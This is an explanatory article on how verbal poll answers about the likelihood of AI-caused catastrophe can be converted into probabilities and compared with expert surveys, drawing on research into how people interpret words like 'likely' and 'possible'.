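# Converting verbal likelihood answers about AI catastrophe into numbers

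## Why polls and expert surveys about AI catastrophe are hard to compare

Pollsters and academics have asked both the public and specialists how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause catastrophic harm to humanity, up to and including extinction. The specialists, mostly AI researchers and practised forecasters, usually answer with a percentage. The public usually picks from a short list of phrases such as "somewhat likely" or "moderate risk". To find out whether the public is more worried than the specialists, researchers have to convert these phrases into numbers, and the available methods do not all give the same result.

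The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In an earlier survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, as Grace and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 27% is a share of respondents and the 5% is a probability, so the two figures don't show that the public is more than five times as worried as the researchers.

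The 27% is the share of voters who picked a particular answer, while the 5% is the probability that the median researcher gave for an AI catastrophe, so comparing their sizes isn't useful. The 27% would be consistent with nearly all voters being more worried than the median researcher, or with most of them being less worried.

### A share of people mistaken for a probability

A median probability is easy to confuse with a share of respondents. The researchers' median of 5% means that at least half of them put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. A journalist who took it to mean that only about 5% of researchers see a high chance of extinction would be wrong to contrast it with a poll in which 61% of the public see a danger in AI. The share of researchers who saw a "high" chance depends on where "high" begins. If it begins at 10%, the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on how Grace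 and colleagues phrased the question. If it begins at 25%, the best guide is a related question about extremely bad outcomes of advanced AI, to which about one researcher in ten answered 25% or more.

Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% of Americans said they believe AI could threaten civilization. A passage from the same report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*, gives the result as 61% who believe AI poses risks to humanity, 22% who disagree and 17% who are unsure. These people said whether they saw a risk, but not how large they thought it was. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% can agree that AI poses risks to humanity, and so can someone who puts it at 90%.

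The closest comparable figure for the researchers is the 57.8% who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The match is loose because the events differ and 5% is only one possible cut-off. Still, the gap shrinks from 56 points to about three when both figures are shares of people.

Loose wording can lead readers to mistake a share of respondents for a probability, even when the result is reported correctly. In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* introduced a Politico poll as one about "the odds" that AI leads to human extinction, then reported that 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk". A hurried reader could easily take 63% to be the odds of extinction.

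### Degrees of belief, averages and ordered answers

For these surveys, a probability is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 100% for how strongly a person expects something given what they know. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles et al., 2019) illustrates this with a coin that you flip and cover without looking. The coin already shows heads or tails, but your probability of heads should be 50% because you don't know which. New information should change your probability even though the coin stays the same. It should rise to about 51% if you learn that the coin was heads-up before the flip, and to 100% if you learn that it has two heads.

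Beliefs about human extinction come in degrees, like beliefs about other uncertain events, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Two careful people can put the probability at 2% and 40%, and no survey can settle which of them is closer to the truth. People can express such a belief as a numerical estimate, which is a percentage or odds, or as a verbal probability phrase, such as "unlikely" or "a real possibility".

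There are several ways to summarize a group's numerical estimates. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 52%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean, or average, is 16%. Two of the five people (40%) gave an answer of 10% or more, and one (20%) thinks extinction is more likely than not. All four percentages describe the same five answers, but the median and mean are probabilities of extinction, while the other two are shares of the group.

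The researchers' answers resemble this example. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, because a minority with high estimates raised the mean without changing the median.

Working backwards from a share to a probability is much harder, because the same share can fit very different mean probabilities. If the 27% of voters who told The Argument "likely" all had 60% in mind and the rest thought extinction impossible, the mean among voters would be about 16%, the same as the researchers'. If the rest thought the chance was 30%, the mean would be about 38%.

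Polls and expert surveys are hard to compare partly because verbal answers have an order but no fixed distances between them. On a scale with the options "very unlikely", "unlikely", "about even chance", "likely" and "very likely", "likely" clearly ranks above "unlikely", but the scale doesn't show how far above. Some scales attach numbers to the options, but the options often cover ranges of unequal width. On some questions, for example, Grace and colleagues assigned 10–40% to "unlikely" and 40–60% to "even chance", which are ranges of 30 and 20 percentage points.

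Nobody can average verbal likelihood answers without extra assumptions. Suppose two people in one group both answer "unlikely", while in a second group one person answers "very unlikely" and the other "about even chance". Which group is more worried depends on the numbers assigned to these phrases. If "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "about even chance" stand for 5%, 25% and 50%, the first group averages 25% and the second 27.5%, so the second is slightly more worried. If they stand for 1%, 35% and 50%, the first group averages 35% and the second 25.5%, so the first is more worried. Both sets of numbers are reasonable. The common practice of scoring the options from 1 to 5 also requires an assumption, namely that all the steps are equal, and under that assumption the two groups tie.

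The median verbal answer can be found by ordering the answers and taking the middle one, without converting them into numbers. If 27% of voters chose "likely" or anything stronger, the middle voter chose something weaker or was unsure. But this doesn't show whether the middle voter's belief is nearer to 1% or to 40%.

A probability also needs a time horizon, the period within which the event must happen. When YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race from any cause, 18% called it at least somewhat likely within the next decade and 51% within the next millennium. Among AI researchers, a time limit made little difference. Grace and colleagues asked one version of their extinction question with no limit and another with a limit of 100 years. The median was 5% on both, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%, respectively. Perhaps most researchers who fear extinction expect it within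 a century if it comes at all. A missing time horizon still matters in a public poll, and The Argument's free article doesn't give one for the 27%.

### Reading a phrase and choosing a phrase

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a side effect is "unlikely", and the patient takes this to mean about 10%. The patient is assigning a number to someone else's phrase. A poll respondent does the reverse, choosing the phrase that best fits whatever belief she has.

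Most of the laboratory evidence is about how people interpret likelihood phrases. In the research that van der Bles and colleagues review, experimenters mostly give people a list of phrases and ask them to put the phrases in order or assign each a percentage, and the percentages differ a good deal from person to person. Poll respondents instead choose a phrase to describe their own belief. Using the laboratory percentages to interpret a poll assumes that people who choose "somewhat likely" have in mind, on average, the same probability that other people assign to that phrase.

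That assumption can fail badly even if nobody misuses a word. A poll could include 100 voters, of whom 80 think the chance of extinction is 10% and 20 think it is 60%. Because people differ in how strictly they use the phrase "somewhat likely", a quarter of the first group (20 people) and three quarters of the second (15 people) might choose it. More than half of these 35 voters think the chance is 10%, and the group's average estimate is about 31%. A laboratory participant asked to put a number on the same phrase might well say 60%.

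These numbers are invented, but the same effect can occur in real polls. Reading studies measure which numbers people associate with a given phrase, whereas poll respondents start with a belief and choose a phrase to express it. Estimating their beliefs from those phrases requires knowing how common each belief is among respondents. If very many respondents consider catastrophe unlikely, even a small fraction of them can make up much of the group that chooses an alarming phrase.

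People asked to assign a number to a likelihood phrase consider it by itself or in a list of phrases. Poll respondents instead choose the best of four or five options, and someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% may find that none of them fits.

### From a belief to a published comparison

A headline that contrasts public and expert views on AI catastrophe is the result of five steps. A voter forms a belief about how likely catastrophe is, she chooses one of the poll's answers, the pollster publishes the share of respondents who chose each answer, someone converts those shares into probabilities, and someone compares the result with an expert estimate.

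Some respondents may have no belief about AI catastrophe until they are asked, and then form one in a few seconds. According to The Argument's *How our surveys work*, the magazine designs its polls so that the median respondent can finish the questionnaire in no more than six minutes. Only 6% of voters in its 2026 poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Many of the "likely" answers may have been casual, or people may sincerely believe extinction is likely but think it is far off or that voting won't change it. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

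Respondents choosing between verbal options each apply a threshold, the probability at which they would move from one option to the next. Two people with the same belief but different thresholds can therefore give different answers. If one starts to say "likely" at 10% and the other at 50%, and both believe the probability is 15%, only the first will be counted as answering "likely" in the published result.

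A poll's headline figure depends on which answers are added together. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. An editor could accurately report 17%, 37% or 63%. Android Central reported on another poll in which 53% of Americans thought it "somewhat or very likely" that AI will destroy humanity, roughly double The Argument's 27%. Sampling error, about two percentage points either way with 3,008 respondents, is far too small to explain that difference. Wording may explain much of it. The Argument warns that the slightest change of wording can lead to "radically different poll results".

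Conversion comes fourth. A typical mistake is to take numbers from people who read a phrase, perhaps about rain or a medical side effect, and apply them to people who chose that phrase to describe the likelihood of AI catastrophe. The usual tool is a conversion table that gives each phrase one number or a range of numbers. A more elaborate method starts with an assumed spread of beliefs in the population and adjusts it until it reproduces the published share of people giving each answer.

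Even when a verbal answer from the public has been soundly converted into a number, the expert number it is compared with may be for a different event, period or survey year. Extinction, a threat to civilization and the permanent disempowerment of humanity are different events, and the AI researchers' median answer of 5% covers the first and third together. Such mismatches can matter even when both groups answer in numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from the one the researchers had answered. Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers. The paper lists five likely reasons for the gap: the audience was self-selected, it came from a different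 population, its question contained an added parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", it chose from bands while the researchers could enter any number, and it answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap each reason accounts for.

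## What numbers people attach to likelihood words

In March 1951, American intelligence officials reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had agreed the wording. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the Board had in mind. Kent replied that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds.

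Kent then asked the other members of the Board the same question. They had all agreed on one sentence about one event, but the probabilities they meant by it ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Communication failed both when the Board members chose a phrase, as poll respondents do, and when the Policy Planning Staff read it.

In 1964, David Wark reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He asked them to rate each of 41 expressions in chances out of 100, in steps of 10 from 0 to 100. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Likely" met this standard, with 83% of analysts within 10 points of their most common answer, 70%. "Unlikely" also met it, with a most common answer of 20%. "Serious possibility" failed, because only 49% of analysts came within 10 points of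 the most common answer, and their answers had two separate peaks.

### "Possible" and its relatives

Kent traced the confusion over phrases like "a serious possibility", "a real possibility" and "a realistic possibility" to two ordinary uses of "possible". In one, the word means only that an event is neither certain nor impossible, and it implies no odds. For example, any horse in a ten-horse race could possibly win, however poor its chances. In the other, "possible" means a fairly low probability, below 40%, 30% or 20%. Adding "serious" or "great" raises the implied probability, but nobody can say by how much. Kent's remedy was to forbid intelligence writers to attach any adjective to "possibility".

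People may also choose these phrases for reasons other than the probability they express. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) describes "a chance" and "a possibility" as affirmative phrases, which draw attention to the outcome happening. A voter who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 5%, but wants people to take it seriously, might therefore call it "a real possibility" rather than "unlikely".

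The largest recent collection of readings comes from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, whose participants gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Kucharski reported in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that participants disagreed most about "realistic possibility". Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers of all 5,174 participants in *Tidy Tuesday*. The average for "realistic possibility" was 57%, but a tenth of people answered 25% or less and another tenth answered 80% or more. Neither the quiz nor Wark's survey included "a real possibility". The closest phrases that have been measured are "serious possibility" and "realistic possibility", and neither has a dependable value.

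The average number people attach to plain "possible" is not very informative. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled six studies and found an average of 43%, with averages in individual samples ranging from 37% to 62%. A number near the middle of the scale may mean that people think the odds are close to even, or that the word tells them nothing about the odds. Wark's method could also make a vague answer look precise, because he recorded a range as its midpoint. Kent's range for "possible", 10% to 90%, would have counted as 50%.

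The same difficulty affects poll statements that contain "could". In the quiz, "could happen" averaged 40%. The 61% of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilization did not necessarily have a probability of about 40% in mind. Many may only have meant that they couldn't rule it out.

### Three ways of measuring a phrase

The simplest way to measure a phrase is to ask people for the one number that fits it best. This gives an average and a spread, and it is quick enough for a quiz with thousands of participants. But people rarely have an exact number in mind. More than half of the answers in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. A difference of one or two points between two phrases' averages, such as 73% for "likely" and 71% for "probable", therefore means little.

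Another way is to ask for the lowest and highest numbers that the phrase could describe. Somebody might say that "unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 40%. Unlike a single number, this range shows how vague the word is for her. But it doesn't show how well each number fits the word, and she may find 15% a perfect example of "unlikely" and 40% a strained one.

A membership function gives every probability a score between 0 and 1 for how well a likelihood phrase describes it, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) developed a way to obtain these scores by having people compare pairs of probabilities.

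A phrase's place on the scale is largely the same whichever method is used. For *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked people for the best single number and the range of acceptable numbers for each of 18 expressions. They also gave people a percentage and asked which expressions suited it. The results were highly consistent. This supports applying reading studies to polls, because choosing a word for a number is closer to what a poll respondent does. Converting poll answers still requires knowing how common each belief is among the respondents.

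### A membership function for "unlikely"

In an experiment from *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987), 20 graduate students looked at red and yellow spinners on a computer screen. The size of the yellow part represented the probability of landing on yellow. The students moved an arrow along a line to show how well a phrase described that probability, without seeing or giving any numbers. For "unlikely", the spinners had a 5%, 14%, 23%, 32%, 41% or 50% chance of yellow.

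Suppose that one person's scores for "unlikely" looked like this. The scores are invented, but the probabilities are the ones from the experiment.

| Chance of yellow | 5% | 14% | 23% | 32% | 41% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "unlikely" fits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

For this person, 14% is the best example of "unlikely". A chance of 5% fits less well, perhaps because she would rather call it "very unlikely", and 50% doesn't fit at all. The numbers she finds acceptable range from 5% to 41%, or from 5% to 23% if only scores of at least 0.5 count.

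Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, describe two ways of reducing such a function to one number. One is to take the probability with the highest score, here 14%. The other is to average all the probabilities, weighting each by its score:

average = sum of (probability × score) ÷ sum of scores

The products add up to 0.564 and the scores to 3.0, so the weighted average is 0.188, or about 19%. The average is higher than the peak because the scores fall slowly as the probability rises towards 41%. The same weights give a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, of about 10 percentage points, all of it within one person's understanding of one word.

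The membership score of 0.4 at 32% means that, for this person, "unlikely" fits a belief of 32% moderately well. It doesn't mean that she has a 40% chance of believing 32% when she says "unlikely", because a membership function isn't a probability distribution. How often she uses the word for such a belief also depends on how often she holds that belief and what else she could say.

A respondent's answer depends partly on which options the poll offers. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 32%, and the only option next to "unlikely" is "about even chance", which she scores at 0.1 for that probability. She will probably answer "unlikely" even though the word isn't a good fit. If respondents pick the best-fitting option, the threshold between two options is the probability at which their membership functions cross. Adding an option can therefore change people's answers when their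 views haven't changed.

A stricter person might give "unlikely" a score of 1.0 at 5%, 0.6 at 14%, 0.2 at 23% and 0 beyond that. His weighted average is 10%, about half of hers. Averaging the two people's functions would produce equal scores at 5% and 14%, a pattern found in neither person's answers. Rapoport and colleagues considered averaging over individuals meaningless for this kind of data. A broad average curve may come from people who each find a word vague, or from people who each use it precisely but for different probabilities.

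According to Budescu and Wallsten, most membership functions rise to a single peak and then fall, while a sizeable minority keep rising or falling towards one end of the scale. Most cover a large range of probabilities, and only a few terms, such as "toss-up" and "even odds", have narrow functions.

Rapoport and colleagues also studied the effect of putting a modifier before a phrase. "Very" generally intensified the phrase, so "very likely" moved towards certainty. "Rather" had no systematic effect. Polls about AI rely heavily on "somewhat", which is close in meaning to "rather", so this result is a reason not to assume that "somewhat likely" sits at a fixed distance below "likely". However, only five people judged each modified phrase.

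The experiment also didn't test how well "unlikely" fits probabilities such as 1% or 0.1%, and many people may think the probability of extinction is that low. The lowest probability that the students judged for "unlikely" was 5%, the same as the AI researchers' median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

### What the averages look like

For more than half a century, researchers have asked people what single probability a likelihood word means to them. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) had 188 men assign probabilities to 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. People placed the negative phrase further from 50% than the positive one; if the two were symmetric, "quite unlikely" would be 21%.

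The same asymmetry appears in later data. In Kucharski's quiz, "likely" averaged 73% and "unlikely" 19%, which add up to 92%. The pooled averages from Andreadis and colleagues are 72% and 18%, a total of 90%.

A pollster can therefore change the converted number by reversing the question, even if nobody's belief changes. Under the quiz averages, a person's answer that human extinction is "unlikely" converts to a 19% chance of extinction. If the same person instead calls human survival "likely", that converts to a 73% chance of survival, which implies a 27% chance of extinction.

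Pooling studies helps with small samples but doesn't remove the differences between studies. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018 and calculated averages for 35 expressions, each of which appeared in at least four studies. Half of the studies had 70 participants or fewer, most relied on students, and only one sampled patients. "Possible" appeared in 22 sets of results, "likely" in 18 and "unlikely" in 14.

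Vogel and colleagues conclude that there is a consensus across studies about what these expressions mean. That seems too strong as a claim about numbers, because for 29 of the 35 expressions the studies differed by more than chance would readily explain. The studies also came from different countries and settings, and where a study hadn't reported its standard deviation, Vogel and colleagues used the average from other studies. A consensus about order is easier to defend. They cite earlier research in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions similarly but attached considerably different numbers to them.

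The lowest average in the meta-analysis was 7%, for "impossible". Few people can really think that an impossible event happens one time in fourteen. Answers can't go below zero, so slips, misreadings and loose uses of the word push the average up, and no errors in the other direction offset them. Averages for other phrases near the bottom of the scale are probably inflated for the same reason. In Kucharski's quiz, "highly unlikely" had an average of 9% but a median of 5%.

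The most thorough source on medical phrases is the review by Andreadis and colleagues, which covers 33 studies of members of the public and 145 terms. People gave numbers for the terms in 24 of the studies, but only 14 terms had enough data to pool, and some of those were the same word counted separately for mild and severe events. "Very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" 10%.

The table combines their results with those of the quiz for phrases that polls use and similar ones. The range of sample averages shows how much studies disagree, and the middle 80% of quiz answers shows how much individuals disagree.

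| Phrase | Pooled average, Andreadis and colleagues | Range of sample averages | Quiz average, Thimons | Middle 80% of quiz answers | Quiz standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | – | – | 94% | 90–99% | 6 |
| Highly likely | – | – | 85% | 75–95% | 11 |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | – | – | – |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | 73% | 60–85% | 10 |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 71% | 60–85% | 12 |
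| Realistic possibility | – | – | 57% | 25–80% | 21 |
| About even | – | – | 50% | 50–50% | 4 |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | – | – | – |
| Might happen | – | – | 40% | 15–60% | 18 |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 19% | 5–30% | 11 |
| Highly unlikely | – | – | 9% | 1–20% | 12 |
| Almost no chance | – | – | 4% | 1–10% | 6 |

The two sources agree closely on "likely", "probable" and "unlikely", although one draws on health studies and the other on a general quiz. This is encouraging, but the quiz participants were highly educated volunteers, mostly native English speakers from Britain and the United States, so they are not a cross-section of voters.

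Neither the quiz nor the two sets of pooled averages includes "somewhat likely", "moderate risk" or "significant risk", which are some of the most important poll answers. Anyone who converts these answers has to use another phrase's value, and the inconsistent effect of "rather" suggests that this value could be far from the right one.

The pooled averages also have confidence intervals, which are easy to misuse. The interval for "likely" is 70% to 74%. It describes uncertainty about the average reading across studies, and it shrinks as researchers collect more data. It doesn't mean that nearly everyone understands "likely" as 70–74%. In the quiz, the middle 80% of answers covered 25 percentage points, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow that range.

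### Drug labels and the bottom of the scale

Officials and the public attach different numbers to the likelihood words on drug labels. European Commission guidelines use "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01–0.1% of cases. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, the public understood the word as about 10% on average, a hundred times the top of the official range. "Common" officially means 1–10%, but the public put it at about 59%. In two studies with 1,053 participants in total, an average of 70% of people gave a number outside the official range, and mistakes were more frequent for words that describe rarer events.

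The patients were interpreting words that officials had defined in an unusual way, so these results don't show that they overestimate every small risk. Everyday language has few phrases that people reliably connect with probabilities well below 1%. Even "almost no chance" averaged 4% in the quiz, with a median of 2%.

This sets a minimum for converted poll answers. Suppose everybody in a poll thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 and picks the lowest option, "very unlikely". Treating "very unlikely" like "highly unlikely" in the quiz would turn their answers into an average of 9%, nearly twice the AI researchers' median. The conversion alone would make the public look more worried than the researchers.

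### Differences between people and consistency within a person

Two people can understand "unlikely" differently even if each always uses it the same way. This between-person variation is separate from whether one person would give the same answer again.

Individuals are fairly consistent in how they interpret likelihood words. The students in the experiment by Rapoport and colleagues judged the same phrases in two sessions, generally one or two days apart. Each student's membership functions were stable, but the functions for a given phrase differed substantially between students. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, also cite earlier research in which people's interpretations remained fairly stable over time. Vogel and colleagues, drawing on research by Dhami and Wallsten, say that each person has a stable vocabulary for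 likelihood that differs from other people's.

This consistency has limits. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski asked quiz participants which of two phrases conveyed a higher probability, and repeated one pair at the end. Some people contradicted their earlier choice. Others ranked two phrases one way in the comparisons and the other way when they gave percentages. Such reversals are unsurprising for phrases like "could happen" and "might happen", because participants split almost evenly on which was stronger.

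What a person means by a likelihood word is fairly stable, so asking the same person twice is more informative than comparing two people. If someone answers "unlikely" one year and "likely" the next, their belief has probably changed. If two strangers give those answers, part of the difference may come from how they use the words. A poll that questions a fresh sample each time can still detect a trend, as long as the mix of meanings in the population stays about the same.

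In percentage points, people differ most over phrases built on possibility. The standard deviation is 20.5 points for "realistic possibility", about twice the 10.3 points for "likely", and 17 or 18 points for "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen". These possibility phrases have averages between 40% and 57%, but being near the middle of the scale doesn't alone explain the variation, because "about even" is there too and has the smallest standard deviation of the 19 phrases, at 3.7 points. People disagree about which words refer to a probability near 50%.

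In ratio terms, people disagree most about the words for low likelihoods. The middle 80% of answers for "likely" ran from 60% to 85%, so the high end was about 1.4 times the low end. For "unlikely" the range was 5% to 30%, a factor of six, and for "highly unlikely" it was 1% to 20%, a factor of twenty. Some of this disagreement is probably error, such as people reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Kucharski removed extreme answers from his own analysis to reduce the effect of such misreadings, while the figures from Thimons are based on every answer. However, the middle 80% already leaves out the most extreme answers.

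For extinction, ratios between probabilities are often a better guide than differences. The gap between 60% and 70% would matter little to most decisions about AI, while the gap between 1% and 10% could matter a great deal. The quiz range for "highly unlikely" extends well above and below the AI researchers' 5% median, so two voters could both choose that phrase even if one was much less worried than the median researcher and the other much more worried.

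There is less evidence on whether people realise how much they differ. Vogel and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Brun and Teigen as finding that most people are unaware of how ambiguous likelihood phrases are and how differently others interpret them. The Yugoslav estimate fits that finding. It was the office's twenty-ninth, and until an outsider asked about the odds, Kent had apparently not noticed that the Board's members meant different things. He then wondered how many of the earlier estimates the members had only seemed to agree on.

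## How the event described changes the number

Averages such as 72% for "likely" come mostly from people who judged the word alone or in ordinary health contexts. Human extinction is far worse than ordinary health problems, and it has never happened. Both differences can change the number a person means by the word, so a value measured without context may be wrong for a poll about AI.

### Rare events and common events

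People take "probable" to mean a higher probability when it describes snow in the mountains of North Carolina in December than in October. This is a base-rate effect, in which the number people attach to a phrase is influenced by how often that kind of event occurs (its base rate).

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) reports two experiments on how the event described changes the number people assign to a likelihood word. In the first, professional weather forecasters read statements about medical situations. On average, they took "chance" to mean 39% when it described the likelihood that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken, but 18% when it described the likelihood of life-threatening effects from a flu shot (results given in Wallsten and Budescu, 1995, *A review of human linguistic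 probability processing*). At work, a US National Weather Service rule let forecasters use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain, but they didn't apply that range to flu shots.

A life-threatening reaction is much rarer and much worse than a sprain, so severity may explain part of that gap. The second experiment removed this problem by having students judge matched forecasts with the same kind of content, which differed only in how probable a separate group had rated the event. Base rates still had a strong effect on neutral words such as "possible" and higher ones such as "usually", but much less effect on low words such as "rarely".

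The students' answers resembled an average of the phrase's own meaning and the base rate. Suppose "likely" means 70% by itself, and a reader gives that meaning a weight of 0.7 and the base rate a weight of 0.3:

number = 0.7 × meaning of the phrase + 0.3 × base rate

With these weights, "likely" means 64% for an event that happens half the time and about 49% for one that happens 1% of the time. The weights are invented, and they would move "unlikely" by just as many points. In the experiment, low-probability words moved less, so people must give the base rate less weight when they read them. The effect should therefore matter more for "likely" answers than for "unlikely" ones in a poll about extinction.

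These experiments are about how people interpret a phrase, but a low base rate can have the opposite effect when people choose one. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, found that context changes how certain people feel about an event even when an expert has given them a number. In one experiment, participants learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria, and then described that chance in words. They tended to choose stronger phrases, such as "somewhat unlikely", if the destination was Calcutta, and weaker ones, such as "quite unlikely", if it was Honolulu.

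If people simply used lower numbers for rarer events, the 30% chance in Honolulu should have received the stronger phrase. Participants later remembered a higher figure for Calcutta than for Honolulu, so they may never have fully accepted the 30%. Windschitl and Weber trace such effects partly to how typical an event seems of its setting, as distinct from how often people think it occurs. Someone who calculates a 30% chance of human extinction might likewise call it "unlikely" because it feels unlike anything in history.

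The meaning of a likelihood phrase also depends on how many outcomes a person considers. Wallsten and Budescu cite experiments in which phrases for low and middling probabilities changed meaning depending on whether there were two possible outcomes or four. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a raffle in which every player holds one ticket. Each player has an "even chance" of winning, but that chance is far below 50%. A voter who imagines four possible futures for AI, one of them extinction, might call a 25% chance of extinction "fairly likely". Another voter who thinks only of extinction or survival might want more than 50% before using those words.

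### Severe events

Researchers disagree about whether a more severe event raises or lowers the number people attach to a phrase. The effect of severity is hard to isolate because severe events are usually rare, so the base rate changes along with the severity. Most studies of health phrases can't be used to measure this effect, because only six of the 33 that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed specified how severe the event was.

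In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton asked undergraduates what probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer. The students gave lower numbers for more serious conditions, as the base rates alone would predict. Weber and Hilton then told them that the conditions were equally common, and the numbers rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

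This account of the results comes from Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003). In their review, Wallsten and Budescu mention only that the numbers were higher on average for more severe events. The drop in the numbers at the highest severity matters a great deal for extinction, which is more severe than skin cancer. However, it could be a base-rate effect that persisted despite the instructions, since students may not believe that skin cancer is as common as warts.

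Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, kept the event the same and changed only its consequences, much as one could compare a flood on empty land with the same flood in a town. People gave higher numbers when the consequences were severe than when they were neutral, and the base rate can't explain this difference because the event was the same. The result agrees with the rise that Weber and Hilton found, but it is harder to reconcile with the fall.

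Other results are inconclusive. Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients responded similarly to likelihood phrases whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death. In another study, people gave numbers for 24 French expressions about a child's chances in a test, and the numbers were higher on average for passing than for failing. This suggests that a bad outcome lowers the number, although failing a test is much less serious than dying.

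Politeness may explain why people sometimes attach higher numbers to likelihood words when the event is severe. Teigen describes doctors who say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it "probably" is. Patients often recognise the understatement and assume a higher probability. A poll respondent isn't breaking bad news to a patient, so an analyst who adjusted her answer in the same way would overstate her belief.

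Patt and Schrag's own experiment is more useful for polls because it tested both how people choose a likelihood phrase and how they interpret one. They gave 152 science students at Boston University one of four questionnaires. Half played a television weather presenter who believed that an event had a 10% chance of happening. They chose one of seven phrases, from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain", to tell viewers how likely it was. The event was either a hurricane that would devastate the Boston area or a few early snow flurries. The other half played viewers, who heard that the hurricane or the flurries were "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a range of probabilities.

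The presenters used stronger words for the hurricane than for the flurries, although both had a 10% probability. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but more students described the hurricane as having a "medium likelihood" or as "likely" or "very likely". The viewers adjusted in the opposite direction, discounting what they heard about the hurricane. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries.

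The two adjustments can cancel out in conversation, but someone who converts poll answers with a general-purpose average applies no discount. If voters talk about extinction as the presenters talked about the hurricane, the conversion will overstate how likely voters think extinction is. The comparison is limited because voters answering a questionnaire, unlike presenters, have no viewers to warn, and because Patt and Schrag didn't make the base rates of the two weather events equal.

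### What avalanche forecasters mean by "likely"

Where mistakes can kill, even professionals may use "likely" for probabilities that most people would call low. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 of the 24 active forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service for *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asking how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was forecast as "possible", "likely" or "very likely". Ten of the 19 put "likely" at 50 or fewer, and one put it at 8.

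Ebert and colleagues suggest that a small probability can count as high when the harm is grave. A 10% chance of rain is "unlikely" in ordinary English, but calling a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche "unlikely" could encourage a skier to take a terrible risk. If each slope carries a separate 10% chance, a skier who crosses ten of them has about a 65% chance of triggering at least one avalanche. A forecaster who won't call 10% "unlikely" has to use a stronger word, which then stands for a lower probability than it usually does.

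Their second explanation is that the forecasters know the technical literature. The official description of the "high" danger level is that triggering is "likely", while in one published calculation the probability at that level is 10% or less. But when Ebert and colleagues asked the same forecasters directly about slopes at the "high" level, the average answer was 64 out of 100, so the forecasters don't seem to have had the published figure in mind.

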